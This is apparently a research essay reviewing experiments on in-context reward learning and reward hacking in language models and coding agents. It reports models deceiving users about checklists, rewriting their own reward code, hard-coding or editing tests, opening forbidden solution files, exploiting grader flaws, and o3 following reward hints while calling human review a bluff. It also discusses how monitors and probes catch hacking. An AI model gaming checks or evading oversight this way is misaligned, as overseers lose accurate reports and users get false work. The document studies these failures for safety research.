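Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, gave models a stream of different questions instead of one problem to retry. In Banking77, one of their five tasks, the model reads a bank customer's message and has to name its intent, such as a declined transfer, without ever seeing the list of 77 possible labels. After each answer, the model gets a sentence of feedback in its context on whether it was right, but not the correct label.

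Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2% over 10,000 messages. The same model reached 86.2% when given as many correctly labelled examples as fit in its context. The 72.2% came from a method that discarded every wrong answer and put a random tenth of the correct ones into each prompt. When the context instead kept all recent answers, right and wrong, learning mostly failed, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Banking77 fell from 17.2% to 10.4%.

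The controls show how much the model itself used the feedback. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's final accuracy when each prompt contained a random tenth of the stored answers. CLINC150 is a similar task with 150 labels.

| Stored answers | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet (starting accuracy) | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| All, without feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All, with inverted feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |
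| All, with true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Only wrong ones, with feedback | 21.4% | 20.8% |
| Only correct ones, with feedback | 66.0% | 81.4% |

In this experiment, where the context did not keep everything, the model gained about 14 points on both Banking77 and CLINC150 from seeing its own unmarked answers, probably because they reminded it what labels look like. True feedback added another 15 points on Banking77 and 19 on CLINC150, and discarding the wrong answers then added 20 and 23. Monea and colleagues write that the gains are negligible without feedback or with inverted feedback, which is true when the context keeps everything but not in this experiment.

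In the last row, every stored answer is marked correct, because a program has already used the feedback to decide which answers to keep. The final gain is therefore no evidence that the model uses rewards. The comparison between true and inverted feedback is better evidence, since only the feedback differs at first. The difference is 18 points on Banking77 and 13 on CLINC150. With 500 test questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain it.

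Monea and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless ones, each the word "label" and a number. The model's own answers without feedback then produced no improvement. When the context kept only correct answers, Llama's accuracy on Banking77 rose from 2% to 45%. This fits the information condition from the previous section, because the model could learn what a label meant only from the feedback. But the program again had to filter the model's answers, since accuracy stayed at 2% when the context included both right and wrong ones.

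### Flipped, random and missing scores

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, added the control that the Game of 24 experiment lacked. They report results for three benchmarks, although their abstract mentions four. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ consist of short programming problems, and ScienceWorld is a text game about science experiments. Their main model, Qwen-3.5-9B, tried each programming problem 50 times and each ScienceWorld task 10 times. For programs, the score was the share of unit tests passed. The context showed earlier attempts with true scores, scores with high and low flipped, random scores or no scores.

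All four versions beat a model that saw no earlier attempts. True scores did slightly better than flipped ones on the programming problems, but most of the improvement remained even with flipped scores. Compared with random scores, true ones raised the final result by 0.5 points out of 100 on HumanEval+ and 2.8 on MBPP+, and lowered it by 0.8 on ScienceWorld. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the 95% confidence intervals on the programming problems extend to 7 and 10 points in favour of true scores, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

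Only a smaller programming test included all six models, and every version of the context in that test held the same five attempts. Kwon and colleagues classified 360 pairs of a model and a problem. In 213 pairs, earlier attempts with true scores didn't help. In 133 they helped, but random or flipped scores did at least as well. True scores beat both random and flipped scores in only 14 pairs (3.9%).

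This count may understate the effect of the scores. True scores won outright in 9.5% of the 147 pairs that improved. If scores made no difference and ties never happened, true scores would still win about a third of the time by chance, so ties must be common. A tie between perfect results can't show whether scores matter.

A measurement of copying is more informative. Let M be the ten attempts in the context, τ one of them and q the problem. Kwon and colleagues calculated how much likelier the model becomes to write τ again because it can see τ:

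$$\Delta(\tau)=\log \pi_\theta(\tau\mid q, M)-\log \pi_\theta(\tau\mid q, M\setminus\{\tau\})$$

They averaged this over the attempt's tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes. For the worst attempt, the average was 0.416 when the context showed no scores, which means each token became about 1.5 times as likely on average. Showing the attempt's true, low score lowered the average to 0.360, and showing a false, high score raised it to 0.474. The model therefore copies an attempt more readily when its score is high, as a learner should, but it copies a failed attempt whatever score is shown.

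Kwon and colleagues compare the false score with no score, and find that the score has 14% of the effect of seeing the attempt. Comparing the true score with the false one gives a difference of 0.114, or 27% of the effect of seeing the attempt. Even so, the score matters much less than the presence of the attempt. Without earlier attempts in the context, 16% of the model's programs matched one of the ten attempts. With all ten present and scored, 31% did, and marking them all as failures reduced this only to about 27%.

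### Whether the results conflict

Monea and Kwon's results mostly agree. Both found that keeping the best attempts in the context helps and that a model handles a record of failures badly. They also agree about feedback in words. Monea and colleagues used sentences from the start, and when Kwon and colleagues replaced the ScienceWorld numbers with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success", flipping the scores did reduce performance.

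The tasks also differ in what information a score can add. In Banking77, the model can use a "correct" to label the next similar message. If a program passes 40% of its tests, the model learns that something is wrong, but not which line. A capable model may already have an equally accurate estimate of the program's quality. In that case, the formula for a display's value gives nearly zero, and flipping the score would do little harm to a model that relies more on its own judgement.

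The disagreement with Song and colleagues is harder to resolve. They also tested GPT-4.1 mini on ScienceWorld, where the best attempt at each task averaged 88 points out of 100, compared with 75 for independent attempts. Their context showed a reward after every action, so the model could see which actions were useful, while Kwon's showed a total for each attempt. Their model was also probably more capable. Kwon's open models have at most 9 billion parameters, and Kwon and colleagues tested none above 100 billion. Different instructions are a less likely explanation, because Kwon and colleagues report similar results when they instructed the model to explore, exploit or reason about rewards.

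It is therefore too strong to say that language models generally carry out reinforcement learning in context. They can use feedback that gives them new information in a form they read easily, but otherwise they largely imitate what is in their context. Flipping the step scores in the Game of 24 would be a fair test of the strongest case, but, as with the inverted bandit, even a large drop in performance would show only that the model uses the scores.

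### Essays that please their judge

A model can also respond to feedback in a way that raises the score without improving the work. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model play both the author and the judge of college application essays. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote it. This cycle ran five times for each of 23 essays originally written by people. Human readers, three per essay, then scored every version with the same rubric, without seeing the earlier versions.

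With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose for later essays.

Whether the author and the judge saw the same context mattered more than how long that context was. Pan and colleagues gave each of them either one or three previous rounds. When both saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores diverged from human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

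They suggest that author and judge share blind spots, so the author drifts towards essays that both overrate. But when a copy of the judge scored the finished essays without seeing the history, its scores stayed close to the human ones, which counts against this explanation. If the essays exploited a weakness of GPT-3.5, this copy should have overrated them too. The history seems to have inflated the scores. Perhaps seeing an author follow its advice biases the judge towards scoring the next version higher.

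Pan and colleagues count any growing gap between the judge's scores and human scores as reward hacking, whatever the author's aims. The author always received the score together with written advice, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An author who ignored the score and followed bad advice would produce the same essays.

A newer paper, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (September 2026), reports larger gaps in automated loops that revise an AI agent to improve its score. Some runs scored 47 out of 47 on contract analysis by exploiting the test set-up, but the same skill scored 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. In another case, the optimiser found keywords that raised the judge's scores and had the agent put them in every answer. This is closer to pursuit than anything in the essay experiment, because the revision targeted the judge's scoring and added nothing to the analysis.

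How easily a judge is fooled depends on both its capability and how it judges. *RLSR* (2025) trained models on scores from other models and found that the trained models quickly learned to fool small judges, but not GPT-4o. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reduced a judge's false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2% by making it commit to its own answer before it saw the candidate's.

### Reflecting on a low reward

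In the essay experiment, the author could do well by writing a better essay. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) used tasks in which only cheating earned a high reward. The five tasks came from earlier work by Denison and colleagues and increase in seriousness. The mildest rewards a model for agreeing with a user's philosophical views. In the middle ones, the model has to flatter a bad poet or report that a checklist is complete when it isn't. In the last, it has to change the code that computes its own reward.

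The model attempts the task and sees its reward. If the reward is too low, the model is prompted to reflect on how it could do better, and it tries again with everything still in its context. On the harder of two checklist tasks, GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,240 single attempts, but with reflection it cheated in 2% of runs. Ten independent attempts would have produced cheating in at most about 0.3% of runs, so repetition alone can't explain the increase. GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview cheated in at most about 1% of single attempts, and reflection raised the rate to as much as 97%. More capable models cheated more often and after fewer reflections. None of the models changed its reward code at this stage.

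More capable models thus showed less of the problem in the essay experiment but more of it here. The two experiments test different skills. A stronger model may judge essays better, but it is also better at working out what a low reward implies when honest work has failed.

In at least some transcripts, the models chose actions because of their effect on the reward. In one, the model honestly reported that the checklist was incomplete, received a low reward, then planned and carried out a deception. But the prompts had told the models that they were in reinforcement learning and asked them to improve a low-reward attempt, so a model that was only following instructions might have done the same. McKee-Reid and colleagues did not test the model with the same number of reflections but no visible reward, so how much of the effect came from showing the reward is unknown.

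Later models still exploit badly specified tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something unintended. All the models tested did this at non-negligible rates in most settings, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate. The tests did not vary whether a model saw its score, so they don't show whether newer models respond more strongly to a displayed reward.

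### Training on what reflection finds

McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-4o mini with expert iteration, which samples many attempts, keeps those with a high enough reward and trains the model to imitate them. The model went through the first four tasks in order. In one version, each training example came from a single attempt. In the other, the model had up to five attempts with reflection, and the successful one became the example. Both versions could generate the same number of tokens. They then tested the trained models without reflection.

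In two of three runs with reflection, the trained model very occasionally changed its own reward code, a task it had never trained on. This never happened after training on single attempts. But two of the three single-attempt runs stopped after the second task because they had produced too few successful examples to continue, while two of the three reflection runs completed all four tasks. The extra training on cheating could explain the difference. McKee-Reid and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about large training runs from experiments this small.

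*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes systems that optimise a score through their weights, through selection among outputs and through persistent prompts. The steps here differ in a similar way, since the reflections changed the text in the context, the reward threshold selected the examples, and only the last step changed the weights. In that step, the model learned to imitate the successful attempt and was not rewarded for reading a score.

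The display still affected training by helping the model find behaviour it almost never tried on its own. A model can't learn a reward hack it never tries, and a visible reward can lead it to try one, even if the trained model's behaviour never comes to depend on the display.

Experiments with fixed weights show how much a model already benefits from seeing scores before training. Training can strengthen an existing use of feedback, as in Banking77, where true feedback already adds 15 points of accuracy. It has much less to build on when a model gains almost nothing from the scores, as in Kwon's programming problems, though it might also teach a model to use scores that it doesn't yet use. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) describes earlier work in which reinforcement learning reduced, but did not eliminate, language models' tendency to repeat the most frequent action in their context.

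*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) comes closer to the training in question. Its method, LaMer, trains a language model over a series of attempts at the same task, and the model writes a reflection after each one. The reward from the next attempt also trains the reflection before it, so the model learns to draw useful lessons from its results. LaMer's training is much like that of the RL² agents, but with text as the memory. It would be a good starting point for an experiment on pursuit if the experimenter altered the displayed results after training.

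An improvement after such training wouldn't by itself show that the model had learned from its rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one gained more than the other. The updates can therefore bring out abilities a model already has, even when the reward carries no information about the task.

To isolate the effect of visibility, an experimenter would train two copies of one model with the same tasks, training reward and number of retries. One copy would see its score, and the other would see a neutral acknowledgement. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) already compares these two kinds of feedback across retries, but without training the model. Its neutral message is identical after right and wrong answers. In its scored condition, a correct answer on a right-or-wrong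 benchmark ends the run, so the model can infer from a request to try again that it failed. The training experiment would have to prevent the copy without scores from inferring its results this way. After training, both copies would be tested with a score that they could raise without doing the task and that they knew to be worthless.

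## Coding agents that read test results

Coding agents usually work with the report from a test run, which has more detail than a score. A line such as "Reward: 3" gives a language model little help in fixing a program. The agent writes code, runs the tests, reads the report and revises the code, repeating this until it submits.

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models in this loop on competitive programming problems. The model had up to three attempts at each problem. After a failed attempt, it received a report listing the failed inputs with the expected and actual outputs, or an error message. In one example, the model's program had printed 13 where the test expected 12. The model switched to a correct but slow method, and the next report showed that the program had run out of time. Its third program was correct and fast.

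Engineers can reward any program that passes the visible tests, or they can use the visible tests only for feedback and base the reward on hidden tests. Gehring and colleagues used hidden tests to stop the model from hard-coding, which means copying expected outputs from the test reports into its code. The final program earned 1 if it passed every visible and hidden test and −1 if it failed any. The model also received small penalties for invalid code and for drifting far from the original model.

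Suppose an honest attempt passes all the tests with probability p, so its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A hard-coded program passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. If only the visible tests count, it earns 1, which is 2(1 − p) more than an honest attempt earns on average. If hidden tests count too, it earns −1, which is 2p less. At p = 0.2, hard-coding gains 1.6 points without hidden tests and loses 0.4 with them. But on a problem the model can almost never solve, p is close to 0 and hidden tests barely discourage hard-coding, because honest attempts almost always fail them too.

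### How a test report differs from a game score

| Game score | Test report | What the difference predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Shows how many points the agent has | Shows which output would pass | Agents can pass without solving the task, unless the designers hide the tests |
| Counts points already earned | Available before the agent submits | Reading it helps even when the rules never change |
| Changes only through play, apart from rare bugs | Sometimes comes from files the agent can edit | Agents will edit tests where they can, and some will find other tricks where they can't |
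| Digits that a game network must learn to use | Words and code that a language model already understands | Cheating can appear before any training on reports, and instructions can reduce it |
| Exact, if points are the reward | Often covers only part of what earns reward | Training with hidden tests teaches an agent to treat the report as evidence |

The rules of an Atari game are fixed, but every new program has its own bugs, and the model can't know in advance which ones it will make. The earlier formula for a display's value therefore gives a test report a positive value on most problems that the model fails at first but could fix.

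A coding agent can also work out what code would pass the tests without seeing any results, if it can read the test file or if the prompt describes how the tests run.

### Learning to use the report

Untrained models gained almost nothing from reports. The table shows the percentage of problems that Gehring and colleagues' models solved when allowed three answers, written either independently or one after another with reports in between.

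| Model | Independent answers | Answers with reports |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, the models often resubmitted the same program despite a report listing its errors. After training, reports raised the smaller model's score by about six percentage points and the larger model's by about ten. When Gehring and colleagues replaced these reports with ones on faulty programs for unrelated problems, the trained models repaired far fewer of their errors. Training had therefore taught the models to use the contents of the reports.

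A model can also rely too heavily on test results. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong test cases into the feedback. In one example, a model wrote a program that passed every correct test, visible and hidden. When the feedback reported a failure on a wrong test, the model rewrote the program to pass it, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Both open-weight and proprietary models made this kind of mistake.

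Chen and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the inverted bandit. A model aiming only to solve the problem might take the unexpected output as a sign that it had misread the description. Training the models on examples with wrong feedback, while basing the reward on correct hidden tests, made them more robust but did not eliminate the problem. This result fits the prediction that hidden tests teach an agent to treat reports as evidence. The bandit network similarly learned to discount false rewards.

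### Learning to fool the tests

Small models rarely cheat on tests without encouragement. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B up to three turns per problem, with feedback from running its code. The model took shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 runs when the prompt was neutral and it couldn't edit the tests.

Training can change this quickly. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wong and colleagues (2025), which started from Qwen 3 4B, a model half that size. The model wrote a single answer to each problem, without seeing a test result. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and a flaw in the set-up let the model's own code replace that function. Before training, the model did this, or tried to, in 0.09% of answers. Within about 80 to 100 updates, it was exploiting the flaw. After 200 updates, it replaced the function in about 93% of its answers to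 evaluation problems, including 79% where the program failed the real tests and 14% where it was correct anyway. A model trained on the same problems without the flaw almost never did this.

The training algorithm, GRPO, helps to explain how such a rare behaviour could take over. It uses the average reward of the answers to the same problem as its baseline, as described earlier, and usually divides the result by their standard deviation. Wong and colleagues used groups of 16. If 15 honest answers fail and one answer earns the reward by replacing the function, the weight on that answer is

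$$\frac{1-\tfrac{1}{16}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{16}\cdot\tfrac{15}{16}}}\approx 3.9$$

A lone hack on a hard problem counts almost four times as much as a correct answer in a group where half succeed, which has a weight of 1. If each update used 256 answers, a rate of 0.09% gives about one attempted hack every four updates, which is enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

Wong and colleagues compared several ways to prevent this. With a monitor that always detected the hack, subtracting reward from flagged answers kept the hacking rate at about 0%, and leaving those answers out of the updates kept it at 0.9%. Penalties based on a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, also held hacking at 0%, although the probe was right only 80% of the time during training. A language model used as the monitor was right about half the time. Penalising the answers it flagged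 still gave some protection, but two of the three runs that left them out of the updates ended in hacking. Inoculation prompting, which presents the hack as acceptable during training so that the model won't do it under a normal prompt, gave very uneven results.

A model can also pick up cheating before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a number puzzle much like the Game of 24, with one file for the solution and another for the tests. The model could read and rewrite both. Most of the training reward came from the tests, with any edits the model had made, while a separate check against the original puzzle measured real success. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat.

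Khalifa and colleagues then had models imitate solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept every solution that passed the tests, as developers commonly do, and about 190 of the 15,599 solutions (1.2%) had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it imitated these solutions first, it cheated on 96% of puzzles by the end. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero.

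This comparison changes two things at once, because the solutions also taught the models how to solve the puzzle. Another experiment isolates the effect of the cheating examples by keeping the total at 2,000 and varying the share that showed cheating. In Qwen2.5-3B, the cheating rate after reinforcement learning levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples showed cheating, and at roughly 50% when 10% or 20% did. The same model had reached about 60% with no examples. The honest examples may therefore have reduced cheating, presumably because a model that can solve the puzzle gains less by cheating.

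Filtering by test results also lets flawed solutions into real training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked 873 solutions from the data used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of these, 19.4% passed their tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the problem report described. Many of these may be honest mistakes rather than cheating, but a filter that uses only test results keeps both.

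EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports much less success in getting models to cheat. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader and trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It tried giving the models one attempt at each problem or several with feedback, and it varied the mix of grader flaws. The models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the scores from the exploitable grader and a secure one grew a fifth as fast as the reward. Part of that gap came from programs that didn't try to cheat but had bugs that weak tests missed.

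Wong and colleagues' much smaller Qwen 3 model may have learned faster because every problem had the same flaw, so each success made the same few lines of code more likely on all of them. With 26 kinds of flaw, a success on one problem helps on another only if the model learns something more general, which EleutherAI suspects Qwen 3 models tend not to do.

An agent that is told about a grader's weaknesses can exploit them without first finding them by chance. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on hard programming problems, using a grader with three known weaknesses. They described the weaknesses either in the prompt or in about 47,000 synthetic documents on which they trained the models beforehand. They also checked the programs with a stricter grader, whose results did not affect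 the reward.

When the prompt described the weaknesses, all four models learned to exploit them. Their pass rate rose on the lenient grader but stayed near zero on the strict one. The prompt had five versions, ranging from a request to cheat to a prohibition. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. When the documents described the weaknesses instead, all four models still learned to cheat, even though the prompt no longer mentioned cheating. The documents had described these tricks as misaligned behaviour, but the models learned how the tricks worked without learning to avoid them.

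For two of the models, Hu and colleagues also made versions that had only the documents or only the reinforcement learning. These versions rarely passed even the lenient grader, so neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning did much alone, at least within 500 updates on problems this hard.

An agent can learn to cheat without reading test results during an episode, as the models of Wong, Khalifa and Hu all did while submitting one answer at a time. EleutherAI showed some of its models feedback between attempts, and they were still slow to learn to cheat. In these experiments, cheating depended more on whether it earned reward and whether the model was likely to try it than on whether the model saw feedback.

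### Hidden, read-only and exposed tests

Other researchers have varied access to tests without training the models. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. An honest solution fails such tests, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating. They prompted models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. GPT-5 still passed 76% of tasks from large software projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong, but only 2.9% of self-contained problems altered in a similar way.

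Zhong and colleagues compared editable, read-only and hidden tests on the tasks from software projects. Read-only tests reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing the tests, but they didn't stop models from writing code that recognised a test case and treated it differently. Hidden tests reduced cheating to close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks.

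The result with hidden tests is weak evidence about what the models were trying to do, because a model can't deliberately produce a particular wrong answer if it has no way of knowing what that answer is. Unlike covering the score in an Atari game, which only removes information, hiding tests also removes a means of cheating.

In the comparison closest to the question of visible results, models' average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38% when they could read about failed tests and submit again. Their success on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%. The models got the reports and the extra attempts together, so either could have caused the increases.

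Instructions made a much bigger difference. On self-contained problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose prompt and in 1% under the strictest one. On the larger tasks, Zhong and colleagues let models hand a flawed task back to a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A model whose goal was to pass the tests would have had little reason to hand the task back. Many of these passes therefore seem to come from misjudging what the user wanted when the model was expected to keep submitting.

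*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard problems with visible, editable tests, and withheld other tests without telling the agents. On the 145 clearly stated problems, the agents hard-coded answers or tampered with the tests in 5 of 435 runs (about 1%). On the other nine, where the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, the agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 runs. The agents could cheat on both kinds of problem, but mostly did so where honest work was likely to fail.

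The hidden tests in *EvilGenie* did not always detect reward hacking correctly. Some legitimate programs failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed a rare case, while some of Claude's rough shortcuts passed all of them. In some runs where Claude hard-coded answers, it covered so few cases that the program failed even the visible tests.

A gap between visible and hidden test results can also appear without any intention to cheat. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents build software against visible tests of single features, and hidden tests then check whether the features work together. The 90th-percentile gap grows by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Some agents stored the visible test answers in lookup tables, while others wrote features that worked alone but failed in combination. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that shaped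 its program's logic around the set-up of one visible test, as a careless but honest programmer might.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) took 89 command-line tasks and added a folder with the reference solution and the grading tests, which agents would normally never see. They recorded whenever an agent opened the files. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each agent did so, under increasingly specific instructions.

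| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 44.9 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 47.7 |
| Avoid unintended solutions | 15.9 | 25.0 | 11.8 | 17.4 | 59.8 |
| Avoid exploiting leaked information | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 52.3 |
| Don't open solution or test files | 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| Don't read this folder | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 16.3 |

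The top row probably overstates cheating. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as a warning to keep out, but it only lists the folder's contents. An agent exploring an unfamiliar project may open such files in good faith. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

The results in the lower rows are harder to excuse. Gemini's increase after the vaguest warning is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance, but its 52.3% after a warning about leaked information is not the same kind of misunderstanding. After running the files, GLM-5.2 reasoned that even the plainest prohibition only forbade reading them.

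The same research also shows that one test of cheating predicts another poorly. Roth and colleagues ran four of these models, all except Gemini, on the earlier benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks and on at most 2% of the *EvilGenie* tasks. GLM-5.2 opened the forbidden files most often of the four but cheated least on *ImpossibleBench*. If each model had a single, stable goal of making tests pass, the rankings should agree more closely.

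Agents opened the exposed files more often on harder tasks, but in *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more when the original task was easy. Both patterns make sense if agents compare the available ways to pass. A solution file is more attractive when the task is harder to solve. In *ImpossibleBench*, models can't pass without cheating, and an easier task mainly makes the cheating code easier to write.

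After the vaguest warning, half of the agents that opened the exposed files did so in the first quarter of the run, which looks more like exploration than a last resort. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) saw a different pattern in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, where three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with the answers in a hidden file. The models often played several games before they first opened the file, and then almost always opened it again. Repetition alone doesn't show that a model has acquired a new aim, because a model that remembers where the answers are has an easy way to win.

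### Separating opportunity from a learned aim

Unlike an opportunity to cheat, which depends on the set-up, an aim that an agent has learned should carry over to new set-ups. In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, the model could exploit the same flaw before and after training, so the rise from 0.09% to 93% came from a change in the model.

That change could be just a habit. A model that adds the same function to every answer doesn't have to consider whether the tests will pass. The 14% of answers that were correct anyway fit this explanation, although a model unsure of its program might also replace the function as a precaution. Each model in *Countdown-Code* also kept to one trick. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen examples of cheating, almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen none, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. But an agent that was trying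 to pass the tests might also keep to one trick for as long as it worked.

A better test is to close the familiar loophole and open a different one. EleutherAI came close to this by training models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and testing them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%. The models were similarly skilled at finding new exploits, but GPT-OSS was much more inclined to use them. It had learned something broader than a fixed trick, though by imitating exploits and not from a reward.

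Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can also produce a broader tendency to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating learned on number puzzles carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where a monitor looked for programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. The models had not practised either trick in the puzzles, but both are simple enough that a model might use them without aiming to pass the tests.

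None of these studies trained matched agents with and without visible results and then compared how often they cheated. Gehring and colleagues came closest, training a second copy of Llama 3.1 8B that was asked to try again but never saw a test report. It solved 10.9% of the test problems, compared with 16.0% for the copy that read reports. The two were not fully matched, because the copy without reports always had to write three programs and could replace a working program with a broken one, whereas the other stopped once it passed the visible tests. The comparison also measured only how many problems the models solved, and hard-coding would have earned neither copy any reward.

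The two-copy experiment proposed in the previous section would take few resources to run in Wong and colleagues' set-up, with a test report in place of the score. The copy with reports would probably find the flaw sooner, because it could read that honest attempts were failing and that the replaced function worked. It might then cheat more often only because it found the flaw sooner. To find out whether reports also change what the model aims for, the experimenters should compare checkpoints that cheat equally often during training.

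## When a stated reward conflicts with the instruction

A coding agent has a reason to read a test report even if its only goal is to write working code. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post from 2026, describes a prompt where following the reward hint doesn't help the user. The user asks for an even number, but stray metadata rewards an odd one, which reverses the example from Højmark and colleagues. The researchers define the gaming rate as the share of responses that follow the hint.

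The researchers built this environment after noticing that OpenAI's o3 wrote increasingly about being evaluated during reinforcement learning. The model often recognised an alignment test, kept reasoning at length and then chose the misaligned action anyway. This didn't fit their first explanation, that it was trying to work out whether a scenario was real or a test of its alignment. In almost every environment, it seemed to be reasoning about the grader or the reward. A request for a number leaves little doubt about whether the scenario is real, and the researchers could change the hint one line at a time.

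They compared an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capabilities-focused training with the released o3, which had also had safety training. The gaming rate varied greatly with the wording of the instructions, but under each wording the late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released model. The table shows how the late checkpoint responded to other changes.

| Change to the prompt | Response of the late checkpoint |
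|---|---|
| Field named "score" or "grade" | Followed the hint, more than earlier in training |
| Field named "cost", "loss" or "evaluation" | Did not follow the hint |
| Hint encoded in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read | Decoded it by reasoning alone, then followed it |
| Statement that following the hint would be misaligned | Still followed it some of the time, even when the statement was emphatic |
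| Notice that a given percentage of responses will be checked against the user's instructions | Reacted somewhat to the percentage, but still followed the hint at times when a check was almost certain |
| Notice that a human will read the reasoning behind any violation | Still followed it some of the time |

### Confusion, a learned pull or a strategy

The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt said outright that doing so was misaligned, so confusion about what the user wants probably doesn't explain all of its behavior. Confusion may explain some of it. A model might mistake the metadata for a correction from whoever runs the system, which would fit the large effect of wording, and the researchers admit that any single response can look like honest confusion.

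The late checkpoint didn't give odd numbers when the metadata said they would be penalized. This control shows that the model doesn't simply output whatever number the metadata mentions. It also counts against the explanation that the model had become careless about instructions in general, because a careless model would have given odd numbers there too. Højmark and colleagues found, however, that the late checkpoint scored lower than the early one on IFEval, a standard test of following instructions.

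A gaming rate depends on the model's beliefs as well as its goals. Suppose a model seeks only reward, and assigns probability q to the metadata describing the real grader and assumes that otherwise the grader checks the user's request. It will follow the hint only if q is above one half, so at q = 0.4 it would obey the user every time. The late checkpoint had trained on many more graded tasks than the early one, so it may just have given the hint a higher probability.

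The notice about checks makes this calculation more interesting. Let x be the share of responses that someone checks, and suppose a checked response earns reward only if it obeys the user. The odd number then earns q(1 − x) on average and the even number earns qx + (1 − q), so the odd number is better only if

$$q>\frac{1}{2(1-x)}$$

With x = 0.3, q has to exceed 0.71, and once x reaches 0.5, no value of q is high enough. A reward-seeker that believed the notice would therefore have stopped following the hint well before a check became almost certain. The late checkpoint may have disbelieved the notice, assumed that checks don't affect reward, or followed the hint without weighing the odds.

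The model seems not to have believed the threat of human review. It often persuaded itself that the threat was a bluff because nobody could review so large a dataset. Yet it trusted another unsupported line in the prompt. A learned pull towards reward may have biased its reasoning. This could also be a fair inference for a model that has encountered many automatic graders and few, if any, human reviewers.

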